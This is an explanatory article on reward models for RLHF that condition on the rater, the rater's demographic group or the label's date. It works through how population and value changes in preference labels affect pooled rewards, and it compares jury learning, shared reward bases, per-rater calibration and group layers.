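# Reward models that take the rater or the collection date as an input

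## Why preference labels change between collection rounds

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward, which should be higher the better people would judge the response to be. Chatbot developers build reward models for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which they adjust a language model so that its responses earn higher rewards. To build a reward model, developers ask people to compare pairs of responses and then fit the model to their choices. These people are the raters, though many papers call them annotators, labelers or crowdworkers.

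Preference labels accumulate over time. Nathan Lambert's chapter *Preference Data*, in an online textbook on RLHF, describes contracts under which a vendor delivers labels in weekly batches, typically for about six weeks. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes more than a million comparisons gathered in weekly batches. For the next generation, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained its reward model on all its preference data except samples with similar responses. After a few years, a dataset holds judgments from many raters, some of whom have left, and the average answer to the same question may have changed. Several research groups have therefore built reward models that take the rater's identity, the rater's demographic group, or the date of the label as input along with the text. How much such an input helps depends on why the labels changed.

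### From choices to rewards

The table below shows an invented row of raw data with realistic fields. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) describes a public dataset of 33,000 conversations from a website where visitors compare two chatbots. Each record includes both conversations, the vote, an anonymized user ID and a timestamp.

| Field | Value | Used in ordinary training? |
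|---|---|---|
| Prompt | My landlord is keeping my deposit. Should I sue? | Yes |
| Response 1 (cautious) | Talk to a tenants' adviser before you file anything. | Yes |
| Response 2 (direct) | Yes. File in small claims court and bring your photos. | Yes |
| Choice | Response 1 | Yes |
| Rater | 0417 | No |
| Date | 12 March 2024 | No |

To learn from such rows, developers need a rule that connects rewards with choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It sets the probability that a rater prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, given the prompt $x$, at

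$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Since only the difference enters the formula, adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing.

Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course built on the same textbook, goes through the training. The developer takes a language model and attaches a layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into one number. The model scores the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$ of each row, and training adjusts its parameters to lower the loss

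$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one, and large when the rejected one scores higher. It takes three lines of code, and its only inputs are the two texts.

The data that reaches the training program often doesn't include the rater or the date. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* page for TRL, a software library for this kind of training, specifies a dataset with only two columns, "chosen" and "rejected". Direct preference optimization trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. The example row for this method in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* has a prompt, a chosen text and a rejected text.

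A reward model that leaves out the rater assumes that the label doesn't depend on who gave it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model, as independence across pairs with "no annotator effects", and adds that real data often violate these assumptions. Even screened raters disagree. OpenAI hired and screened about 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and they agreed with each other about 73% of the time, a rate the paper describes as quite high.

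A reward model can still be fit when raters disagree, but the disagreement affects what the reward means. A pooled reward model is trained on all labels together, with no record of who gave them or when. On a pair that many raters have judged, it learns the reward difference that reproduces the share of votes. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) cites the general result that when raters differ, the fitted reward converges, even with unlimited data, to the Borda aggregate, which ranks options by how often they win against the others. An option's rank therefore depends on which raters vote.

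### Two groups, two rounds

Suppose a developer shows raters the deposit question and its two responses in two collection rounds a year apart, with the same instructions. Any difference in the labels must then come from the raters. Real rounds seldom repeat items, because developers want comparisons between responses from their newest model. As *Llama 2* warns, a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on outputs unlike its training data.

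In round 1, group A gives 80% of the labels and prefers the cautious response 70% of the time. Group B gives 20% of the labels and prefers it 30% of the time. The pooled rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62.$$

In round 2 the pooled rate is 46%, and a majority for the cautious response has become a majority for the direct one.

The average preference label can change between rounds because different people are rating (a *population change*) or because the same people now judge differently (a *value change*). Suppose group A gives 80% of the labels and prefers a given type of response 70% of the time, while group B gives the other 20% and prefers it 30% of the time. The pooled rate is 62%. If group A's share falls to 40% and group B's rises to 60%, the pooled rate falls to 46% without anyone changing their mind. It also falls to 46% if the shares stay the same but group A's rate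 falls to 50%.

| | Group A's share | Group A's rate | Group B's share | Group B's rate | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 80% | 70% | 20% | 30% | 62% |
| Round 2, population change | 40% | 70% | 60% | 30% | 46% |
| Round 2, value change | 80% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 46% |

A developer who has only the chosen and rejected texts sees the preference for the cautious response fall from 62% to 46% whether the mix of raters changed or their preferences did. Both may also have changed. If group B's rate stays at 30%, the total is also 46% when group A supplies half the labels and its rate is 62%. Pooled rates therefore can't show how much of the fall came from each cause. Even the round 1 total is ambiguous, since a single group whose members all prefer the cautious response 62% of the time would produce it too. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) quotes a formal version of this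 point, that pairwise choices from raters of different, unknown types do not identify the mix of preferences behind them, and that one would need rankings of three or more responses.

Work on changing preferences does not always separate raters changing their minds from changes in who the raters are. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) attributes "preference drift" to new information and social influence, which change people's minds, and also to shifts in the demographics of the people asked. Ordinary training assumes fixed preferences, so, as Son and colleagues point out, it treats either kind of change as label noise. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) separates the two causes on the grounds that a changing pool of raters would not produce changes within any one rater.

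In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) converted raters' choices between chatbots into Elo scores, the rating scale used in chess. The scores were closer together than in an earlier experiment at Anthropic. The researchers thought the main reason was a difference in how the models had generated their text, but they also named two possible changes in the raters. The set of crowdworkers had changed, which is a population change, and crowdworkers' expectations had changed as they got used to better models, which is a value change. The scores alone can't distinguish the effects of the two. The pool of raters did change during the project, and at one stage roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data, so a few arrivals or departures could plausibly have moved the averages.

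### What a pooled reward model learns from both rounds

Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the reward difference $d$ turns a preference rate $p$ into

$$d = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In round 1 the cautious response leads by $\ln(0.62/0.38) \approx +0.49$. In round 2 it trails, at $\ln(0.46/0.54) \approx -0.16$. A pooled reward model has to give the pair one difference, because its input is the same text both times. If the two rounds are equally large, the cautious response wins a share $\bar p = (0.62 + 0.46)/2 = 0.54$ of all the labels, and the average loss on the pair is

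$$\mathcal{L}(d) = -\bar p \log \sigma(d) - (1-\bar p)\log \sigma(-d).$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(d) - \bar p$, so the loss is lowest where the predicted rate equals 54%, at $d = \ln(0.54/0.46) \approx +0.16$.

That number describes neither round. It is a third of the round 1 lead, and for round 2 it has the wrong sign: RLHF on this reward would push the chatbot toward the response that most of the current raters turn down. More data of the same kind would only fix the figure more precisely. It also depends on purchasing. Had the developer bought three times as many labels in round 1 as in round 2, the pooled rate would be 58% and the difference about +0.32. (A real network shares its parameters across millions of prompts and will not match any single pair this exactly, but the pull toward the average is the same.)

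### Which of the old labels are still good

If the population changed, the round 1 labels remain accurate reports of what group A and group B think. There are just too many from group A. Survey statisticians correct such samples with weights, and Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply the method to training labels. Each label gets a weight equal to the group's share of the target population divided by its share of the rater pool. With round 2's mix as the target, group A's old labels get $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$ and group B's get $0.6/0.2 = 3$. The reweighted round 1 rate is then

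$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 3 \times 0.3 = 0.46,$$

which is the round 2 figure, recovered from labels a year older.

Eckman and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation using tweets. They gave two equally large groups different tendencies to call a tweet offensive, deleted half of one group's labels, and trained classifiers on the remaining labels. The predicted probabilities strayed further from the true proportions as the difference between the groups grew. Duplicating the depleted group's remaining labels corrected this error. F1 scores, a common measure of accuracy, hardly differed between the corrected and uncorrected versions, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss the problem. For hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, the correction clearly helped only on ambiguous tweets.

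Reweighting requires knowing which group each rater belongs to. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) keep the rater in every row of the data. They weight raters toward the make-up of the US adult population, using selection probabilities from the kind of lottery that fills citizens' assemblies. They note that public preference datasets rarely include such demographic detail.

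Such weights do not correct for a value change. Group shares are 80% and 20% in both rounds, so every weight equals 1, and the old labels still give 62% when the current rate is 46%. Group A's round 1 labels record an opinion that group A, on average, no longer holds. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert says that preferences "drift during and after labeling" and sees this as a problem for the practice of collecting a label once and training on it repeatedly.

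People can answer the same question differently without having changed their values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review decades of survey research in which respondents had no settled opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. Such answers don't shift a group's average if they are equally random in both rounds. In two preference datasets, however, Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistency that leaned in a particular direction, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A reworded instruction could therefore change the labels in a way that looks like a change in values.

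Misdiagnosing the change can make estimates less precise or wrong. Suppose each round contains 1,000 labels. If the population changed and the developer discards round 1 as out of date, they lose 800 of the 1,200 valid labels from group A, and the standard error of group A's estimated rate rises from 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If group A changed its mind but the developer suspects a new population and reweights round 1 to 40% group A and 60% group B, the result is 46%, which matches round 2 exactly. The match is a coincidence of that particular mix. For users split evenly between the groups, the reweighted labels predict that 50% prefer the cautious response, when the true figure is 40%.

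## Rater identity as an input

The invented row about the landlord's deposit includes a rater number, 0417, which ordinary training discards. A rater-conditioned reward model keeps it. The model takes the prompt, the response and the rater, and its output $r_i(x,y)$ is the reward for rater $i$ in particular. Apart from the subscript, the Bradley-Terry formula stays as it was:

$$P_i(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_i(x,y_1) - r_i(x,y_2)\big).$$

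In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) work out how much a developer can gain from knowing the rater. A developer who must give everybody the same response can do no better than follow the majority. In round 1 of the deposit example, that means giving the cautious response, which agrees with 62% of the choices. A developer who knows the rater can give group A the cautious response and group B the direct one, and agree with 70% of the choices in both groups. With a mix of 40% group A and 60% group B, the best single response agrees with 54% of the choices, while tailored responses still agree with 70%. If everyone had the same preferences, knowing the rater would not help, and Barreto and colleagues show that the larger model, which takes the rater as an input, would then generally need more labels to do equally well.

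Few raters give enough labels to train a separate reward model for each one. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, found that separate models needed about 25 times as much data from each person as a method that shared most of its parameters among people. All the designs below also share most of their parameters among raters. They differ in how many numbers they use to represent each rater, from 32 down to two.

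### Jury learning

The idea of modelling every rater and then choosing whose judgments count comes from content moderation. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) wanted a classifier for toxic comments that would not simply reflect the judgments of the largest group of raters. They used a public dataset of 107,620 social media comments. Five raters from a pool of 17,280 had scored each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). If a score of 1 or more counts as toxic, raters disagreed 35.9% of the time.

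Gordon and colleagues treated this as a recommendation problem. A film service predicts what a viewer will think of a film from that viewer's ratings and those of similar viewers. Moderation is harder in one respect, because nobody has rated a new comment, so the prediction has to start from the text. A language model pre-trained on tweets turns the comment into a vector. A second vector, of 32 numbers, represents the rater. It starts out random, and training adjusts it to help predict that rater's scores. Further vectors represent the rater's demographic groups, and these vectors help when the rater has given few labels.

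All these vectors enter a Deep & Cross Network, a type of network designed for large recommender systems. Some of its layers multiply entries of different vectors, so the effect of a comment's content can depend on who is reading it. Others are ordinary dense layers that pick up less regular patterns. The network outputs one number, which predicts the score this rater would give this comment.

A jury is a chosen set of modelled raters whose predicted judgments the program combines into one decision. The developer describes the seats, usually twelve, for instance six women and six men with a given political balance. The program fills the seats with random raters from the dataset who fit the description, predicts each rater's score, and takes the mean. It does this for 100 juries and returns the median of their means. A few badly modelled raters hardly affect the median, but an error shared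 by most raters will still shift it. The share of juries that reached the same verdict serves as a measure of uncertainty. The program can also search for the smallest change of seats that would reverse the decision.

On 5,000 comments held out from training, the pooled classifier's predictions differed from individual raters' scores by 0.90 points on average. The error was 0.81 for a version given only the raters' groups and 0.61 for the full model. Most of the improvement came from information about the individual rater. The improvement was largest where the pooled classifier did worst. The error fell from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black raters and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian raters.

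Gordon and colleagues also tested predictions for whole juries. No comment had twelve labels, so they used 550 cases with ten labels each and compared the mean of the ten predictions with the mean of the ten real scores. The error was 0.27, against 0.41 for the pooled classifier. An average of only ten scores depends a good deal on who the raters are.

Eighteen moderators of online communities then composed juries for an imaginary platform. Gordon and colleagues analysed sixteen of the juries, excluding two because the moderators had picked "Other" to mean "any". The share of non-White raters in the juries was 2.9 times that in the original data, and the share of non-binary raters was 31.5 times. For raters drawn for these juries, the pooled classifier's error rose to 1.05, while the jury model's stayed at 0.62. On average, the juries changed 13.6% of the classifications. Raters disagreed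 more about the comments whose classification changed (46.4% disagreement, against 37.2% for the rest). But the comparison changes both the model and the mix of raters. A jury with the dataset's own mix would also have flipped some comments, and the study did not include one, so the effect of the mix can't be separated from that of the model.

If developers trained this design on choices between responses instead of toxicity scores, it could deal with a population change. Suppose group A's share falls from 80% to 40%. The developer keeps the model and changes the seats. A jury of five raters from group A and seven from group B gives the cautious response

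$$\frac{5 \times 0.7 + 7 \times 0.3}{12} \approx 0.47$$

of its votes, close to the true 46%. A value change is another matter. If the same members of group A chose the cautious response 70% of the time in round 1 and 50% in round 2, each of them still has only one vector, and the best it can do is predict 60%. A jury that is 80% group A then gives $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.54$, the same wrong answer as the pooled reward model. The design needs rater vectors that can change with the collection date before it can do better.

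### Shared reward bases with personal weights

In 2025 three research groups independently proposed a simpler architecture for comparisons between chatbot responses. Bose, Xiong and colleagues, mostly at Meta and the University of Washington, presented theirs in *LoRe*. Shenfeld and colleagues, mostly at MIT, called their version PReF, and Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind called theirs a reward-feature model.

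If one rater prefers formal responses and another casual ones, a pooled reward model suits neither, as *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) points out. The alternative is to let the network output several rewards, of which one might measure formality and another length. Each of these is a reward basis, and a rater's own reward is a weighted sum of them:

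$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_{ij}\,\phi_j(x,y).$$

All raters share the network that computes $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_J$, and each rater has their own $J$ weights. The developer trains the network and these weights together on all the raters' labels. To add a rater later, the developer can freeze the network and fit only the new rater's weights by logistic regression, a problem with a single best solution that standard methods find reliably.

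The deposit question needs only one basis. Let $\phi_1$ measure caution, and let the cautious response score 1 higher on it than the direct one. A rater with a weight of $+0.85$ then prefers the cautious response with probability $\sigma(0.85) \approx 0.70$, like group A, and a rater with a weight of $-0.85$ prefers it with probability 0.30, like group B.

The network learns whichever bases best explain the labels, without being told to measure traits such as caution or formality. Shenfeld and colleagues trained theirs on simulated people with known tastes and asked GPT-4 to describe each basis from its highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The descriptions included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", close to the tastes they had given the simulated people. On PRISM, a public dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries judged chatbot responses, using more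 than six bases helped little when each person had given 40 labels.

#### Signs and scales of the weights

Shenfeld et al. and Barreto et al. allow weights of either sign, while Bose et al. require weights that are nonnegative and sum to one. This rules out a weight of $-0.85$ on caution, so group B needs its own basis that rewards directness. Training can produce one if the raters include people like group B. Otherwise, no choice of weights will represent such a person later.

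The weights also have no fixed meaning outside the model that produced them. Doubling every basis and halving every weight leaves all the predictions unchanged. More generally, as Shenfeld and colleagues note, any invertible matrix $R$ gives an equivalent solution,

$$w^\top \phi = (w^\top R^{-1})(R\,\phi).$$

Adding a penalty on large weights fixes the scale and makes training more stable, but the bases can still rotate into one another. If a developer trains a new model after each collection round, a rater's first weight can therefore drop from 0.85 to 0.40 even if the rater's preferences haven't changed. Weights from different rounds can be meaningfully compared only if they belong to the same frozen bases.

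Overlap between raters also matters. Shenfeld and colleagues call the learning problem ill-posed when no two people judge the same pair of responses, as in most datasets. PRISM has no such overlap, so they used language models to simulate raters until every prompt had 50 judgments. Bose and colleagues used PRISM without additions, but they trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen existing reward model.

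#### How well the weights predict

Bose and colleagues tested their model on new pairs from raters who had supplied training labels. On PRISM, it predicted 71.0% of choices, compared with 64.0% for a pooled model, with only about four training examples per rater. For 20 workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, with 150 labels each, it predicted 66.2%, compared with 63.2% for the pooled model. The gain was larger for simulated raters with very different tastes, at 94.3% compared with 86.3%. Those raters were weighted mixtures of ten existing reward models, the structure the method assumes, so the results for real raters are a better guide to how well it works.

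Barreto and colleagues tested whether a developer can train an ordinary pooled model and add personal weights afterwards. Their simulated raters each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text. Refitting the last layer of the finished pooled model for each person, using ten labels, did not improve it. Bases that they had learned with the rater IDs reached about 70% from the same ten labels. Pooled training does not reward a model for preserving the distinctions on which raters disagree, so a developer who deletes the IDs before training may not be able to personalize the model later.

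Other designs personalize different parts of the model. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) splits each adapter, a small matrix that adjusts a large model's parameters, into one matrix shared by all raters and another specific to the individual. In *CoPL*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025) derive each rater's vector from a graph that links raters to the responses they chose or rejected. The vector determines which of several sub-networks scores a response.

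#### More raters or more labels

Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a model's average loss on its training labels can be from its average loss over the whole population of users. Let $m$ raters give $n$ labels each, and scale the loss to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\,\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

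$V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the loss across one rater's labels, averaged over raters. $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the average loss from one rater to the next. Only $V_{\text{within}}$ is divided by $n$, so extra labels from the same people cannot reduce the part of the error that comes from having asked too few people. The invented values $V_{\text{within}} = 0.04$, $V_{\text{between}} = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$ give these results:

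| Raters | Labels per rater | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |

The bound is lower with a thousand labels from a thousand people than with an unlimited number of labels from a hundred people. For a fixed number of labels, it is lowest with one label per rater. This version of the bound applies to a model chosen in advance. For a model that training selects from many candidates, Barreto and colleagues add a term for the number of candidates, and the roles of $m$ and $n$ stay the same.

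Collecting one label per person is still a poor way to fit weights, since a single choice gives almost no information about a rater's position on six or more bases. The pools that developers use are usually far from this extreme. By this bound, Bai and colleagues would have gained little from more labels by the few crowdworkers who supplied most of their data.

### Whether bases from one pool suit another

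When the raters change, keeping the bases and fitting new weights works only if the new raters differ from one another in the same ways as the old ones. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) tests this on judgments of faces, artworks, photographs, jokes and smells, using ten public datasets and about 20,000 raters.

Higashi compared three models that give people increasing freedom to differ. The first assumes everyone makes the same judgments. The second lets people put different positive weights on shared axes, so they all prefer the same end of each axis. The third also lets a person prefer the opposite end. Positive weights were enough for faces, but allowing reversals improved the predictions for artworks. People's weights on an axis from abstract to figurative art varied continuously, and 28% of raters preferred the opposite end from the average.

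A different group of 129 university students in Japan and China then judged some of the same artworks. Among these students, 3.1% had weights that pointed away from the population's overall direction, compared with 9.6% of the original raters. The amount of reversal therefore depended on the raters rather than the artworks.

The axes carried over much better than the spread of weights. Higashi measured how much personal positive weights raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings. For the students, a model trained on their own ratings raised it by 0.028, and a model trained on the original raters raised it by 0.043. The original raters' axes may have worked better for the students than the students' own because more people had helped to fit them. For the original raters, a model trained on the students raised the correlation by 0.085. Models trained on equally small samples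 of the original raters raised it by 0.093 to 0.116, but they used 100 ratings per person instead of 50.

This is encouraging for a population change, because bases from an old pool may remain usable even when the distribution of weights does not. A developer who assumes the old distribution would misjudge how many people disagree with the majority. The evidence is indirect, though, because Higashi's data contain no chatbot responses. People can see at a glance whether a picture is abstract or figurative, while chatbot responses differ in accuracy, tone, politics and much else.

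Direct evidence on chatbots is limited. Shenfeld and colleagues took base reward functions learned from simulated people, fitted weights for 28 volunteers from 15 choices each, and rewrote GPT-4o's answers to suit them. The volunteers preferred the rewritten answer to GPT-4o's default answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). It's unclear how well a rewrite with average weights would have done, because the comparison was only with the default answer.

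Higashi's results also bear on the rule that weights can't be negative. A model with that restriction can still fit raters whose preferences are reversed by learning separate axes for them, such as a separate basis for directness for group B. A good fit with positive weights therefore doesn't prove that everyone agrees on which end of an axis is better. Higashi checked the signs separately by estimating each rater's weights directly from that rater's own ratings.

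### Calibrating each rater's scale

When raters give scores instead of choosing between two responses, they differ in another way. One person's scores run from 60 to 80, while another uses everything from 0 to 100. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this with two numbers per rater. (The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage.) Raj first trains a pooled reward model in the usual way and then leaves it alone. Rater $i$'s score for response $k$ is modelled as a straight line,

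$$s_{ik} = \alpha_i\,\hat r_k + \beta_i + \varepsilon_{ik},$$

where $\hat r_k$ is the pooled reward, measured from the average over the responses that this rater scored. The offset $\beta_i$ is then the rater's typical score, the slope $\alpha_i$ is the number of points that one unit of reward is worth to them, and $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is what the line fails to explain.

Ordinary least squares would give each rater a line, but a line through six points is unreliable. Raj therefore uses shrinkage, which pulls a rater's estimate toward the average of all raters, more strongly when that rater gave few labels. For the offset,

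$$\tilde\beta_i = \omega_i\,\hat\beta_i + (1-\omega_i)\,\bar\beta, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_i}, \qquad V_i = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_i}.$$

Here $\hat\beta_i$ is the rater's own estimate, $\bar\beta$ is the average, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true offsets across raters, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the unexplained part of a score, and $n_i$ is the number of scores the rater has given. If raters differ widely and this one has given many scores, $\omega_i$ is close to 1 and the rater's own estimate barely changes. The slope uses the same formula with its own $\tau^2$, and its $V_i$ is also divided by the variance of the rewards among the responses the rater scored.

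Raj's estimates for PRISM are $\tau^2 = 115.7$ for offsets, $\tau^2 = 26.2$ for slopes and $\sigma = 23.5$. Raters gave between 6 and 144 scores. In an invented example, one rater gave 6 scores and another gave 144. Both have an estimated offset of 80, where the average is 60, and an estimated slope of 20, where the average is 10. Their rewards have a variance of 1.

| | 6 scores | 144 scores |
|---|---|---|
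| $V_i$ | 92.0 | 3.8 |
| Weight on own offset | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Offset after shrinkage | 71.1 | 79.4 |
| Weight on own slope | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Slope after shrinkage | 12.2 | 18.7 |
| Predicted score for a response one unit above average | 83 | 98 |

Without shrinkage, both predictions would be 100, and with one line for all raters, both would be 70. Six scores are enough to suggest that a rater is generous, but they are much weaker evidence of how steeply the rater's scores rise with the reward.

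Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM raters by predicting held-out scores. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 25.52 points with one line for all raters, 23.73 with an unshrunk line per rater, and 23.33 with shrinkage, an 8.58% reduction from the single line. When Raj held out whole conversations, a stricter test, the reduction was 5.88%. Predictions improved for 71.9% of raters and worsened for the rest. With only about three scores per rater, the method did worse overall than a single line.

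Most of the gain comes from the offset. Shrinking the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and this gain appeared even when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information about the responses. The method had largely learned which people give high marks. This helps predict scores but provides very little information about which responses people like.

#### Why pairwise accuracy cannot change

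Subtract the calibrated rewards of two responses for one rater:

$$(\alpha_i \hat r_1 + \beta_i) - (\alpha_i \hat r_2 + \beta_i) = \alpha_i(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2).$$

The offset cancels when two responses are compared, and a positive slope cannot change the sign of the difference, so the calibrated model ranks the responses in the same order as the pooled model. Raj found the same accuracy, 68.34%, with and without shrinkage (one of the 1,394 slopes was slightly negative, but not enough to alter the figure). Calibration can still change how confident a prediction is. If the slope carries over to choices, doubling it raises a predicted probability of 73% to 88%. The Bradley-Terry loss, which depends on such probabilities, fell by 5.7%.

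Raj reports that pairwise accuracy rose after a further step, which was to relabel preference pairs with the calibrated reward and train on the new labels. The gain was 12.9 percentage points for one language model. If those labels record only which response scored higher, the pooled reward would have produced the same labels, so the gain can't be due to the calibration.

The same algebra applies to any group of raters, because the average of lines with positive slopes also has a positive slope. Every mix of raters therefore puts the responses in the same order. In the deposit example, where group A prefers one response and group B the other, this design would predict that both groups prefer the same response. It also could not reproduce the reversal of the majority preference in round 2, whether the raters or their opinions had changed.

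### A rater's scale and a rater's values

A rater's scores depend on their values, which determine which responses they consider better, and on their use of the scale, which is how they turn an opinion into a number. Two people with the same values can therefore give very different scores if they use the scale differently. Raters can also have similar average scores but disagree about which response is better in every pair.

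The slope in PEBS mixes the two. In a least-squares fit it equals

$$\hat\alpha_i = \rho_i \, \frac{\text{spread of the rater's scores}}{\text{spread of the pooled rewards}},$$

where $\rho_i$ is the correlation between the scores and the pooled rewards, and spread means standard deviation. Let the rewards have a spread of 1. A rater who largely agrees with the pooled model ($\rho = 0.8$) but keeps to a narrow band of scores, with a spread of 10, has a slope of 8. So does a rater who mostly disagrees with it ($\rho = 0.32$) and uses a spread of 25. What separates them is how far their scores fall from the line, about 6 points for one and 24 for the other, but Raj's formula uses a single $\sigma$ for everyone. Raj's own analysis suggests that values play a large part, since it attributes the variation in slopes on PRISM mainly to differences in values and not to noise in the ratings.

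Shrinkage makes this worse for people who hold unusual views and have given few labels. Suppose a rater's estimated slope is $-5$ because they tend to like what the pooled model scores low. With 144 scores, the shrunken slope is about $-3$, which still reflects the disagreement. With six scores, it is about $+7$, and the model predicts that this rater likes what most people like. Raj recommends checking minority raters separately whenever a decision depends on people with extreme views.

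Jury learning can confuse scale and values for a different reason. Its rater vectors encode anything that helps to predict a score, including a habit of marking everything one point higher. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work on the same dataset in which a simple offset per rater predicted individual scores far better than a standard classifier. They did not test such a model against their own, so part of the fall from 0.90 to 0.61 may reflect differences in leniency. These differences also affect verdicts, because the line between toxic and not toxic lies at a score of 1, and raters who readily use the label "slightly toxic" push comments over it. Whether that counts as scale or values is partly a matter of definition, since a low threshold for calling something toxic can be a considered opinion.

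Reward bases avoid the problem when they learn from comparisons, because a generous rater and a severe one choose the same response from a pair. But they can't distinguish a rater who clicks at random from one who sincerely finds the two responses equally good, since both choose each response about 50% of the time and end up with weights near zero. Each of the three raters below differs from the average rater in one way.

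| Rater | Jury learning, trained on scores | Reward bases, trained on pairs | PEBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores everything 20% of the scale higher, same rankings | Different vector | Same weights as the average rater | Higher offset |
| Average score, opposite rankings | Different vector | Weights of opposite sign, or other bases | Negative slope, which may turn positive if labels are few |
| Answers at random | Predictions that hardly depend on the comment | Weights near zero, or bases that cancel out | Slope near zero |

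The distinction matters when scores change between rounds. Suppose the members of group A get used to better chatbots and score every response ten points lower in round 2. A model trained on scores would register a change in every member, even though each member would still choose the same one of the two answers about the deposit.

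## Demographic group as an input

A group-conditioned reward model takes the rater's demographic attributes, such as age, gender or education, as an input, and its output $r_g(x,y)$ is the reward for people with attributes $g$. It can therefore make predictions for a new rater or a deployment user who states her attributes, as long as similar people have given labels. For example, it can predict the preferences of a 30-year-old woman with a college degree from the labels of similar women. A reward model that identifies raters by number can predict little about a new person's preferences, because training has produced no vector or weights for them.

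Group labels could also help when the mix of raters shifts, because a developer could estimate each group's preferences and recombine them in new proportions. Both uses depend on how well raters' attributes predict their preferences. Researchers have tested this mostly on ratings of toxic, offensive or polite text, for which several public datasets include the raters' demographics.

### How attributes enter the model

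The simplest way to give a model the rater's demographic attributes is to write them out as text. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) put a line such as "hispanic/latino, 40 to 44 years old, a woman, a college degree" before the text to be rated. They fine-tuned a language model with a prediction layer on top, the architecture that reward models use. Training determines how the added words affect the prediction, and including another attribute takes only a few more words.

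Another way is to give each group some parameters of its own. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, started from a model in which a shared network turns a comment $x$ into a vector $h(x)$ and each rater $i$ has a separate output layer $f_i$. Between the two they inserted a linear layer $G$ for each group, so that the prediction became

$$\hat y_i(x) = f_i\big(G_{g(i)}\,h(x)\big),$$

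where $g(i)$ is the rater's group. If the attribute is age, everyone aged 25 to 34 shares one layer, and all their labels help to train it.

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, use routing. Their model, DEM-MoE, contains several small sub-networks called experts. It joins a vector for the text, a vector for the rater and vectors for the rater's attributes into one input $z$. A gate computes a weight for each expert, and only the two or three experts with the highest weights contribute:

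$$p = \text{softmax}(Wz + b), \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top } k} p_j\, f_j(z).$$

A final layer turns the output into a rating. Extra terms in the training loss push the experts to differ and to share the work, so that some may come to specialize in particular groups without being assigned to them in advance.

### Raters who appear in the training data

For the 2023 experiment, Orlikowski and colleagues took 111,780 labels by 5,002 raters from the toxicity dataset used for jury learning. They compared the model without group layers, the model with them, and a control in which they shuffled raters among the groups at random. The control has as many parameters as the real version and the same group sizes, but its groups carry no demographic information. These are the F1 scores for gender, on a scale from 0 to 100:

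| Raters | No group layers | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Female | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Nonbinary | 56.33 | 56.80 | 58.00 |

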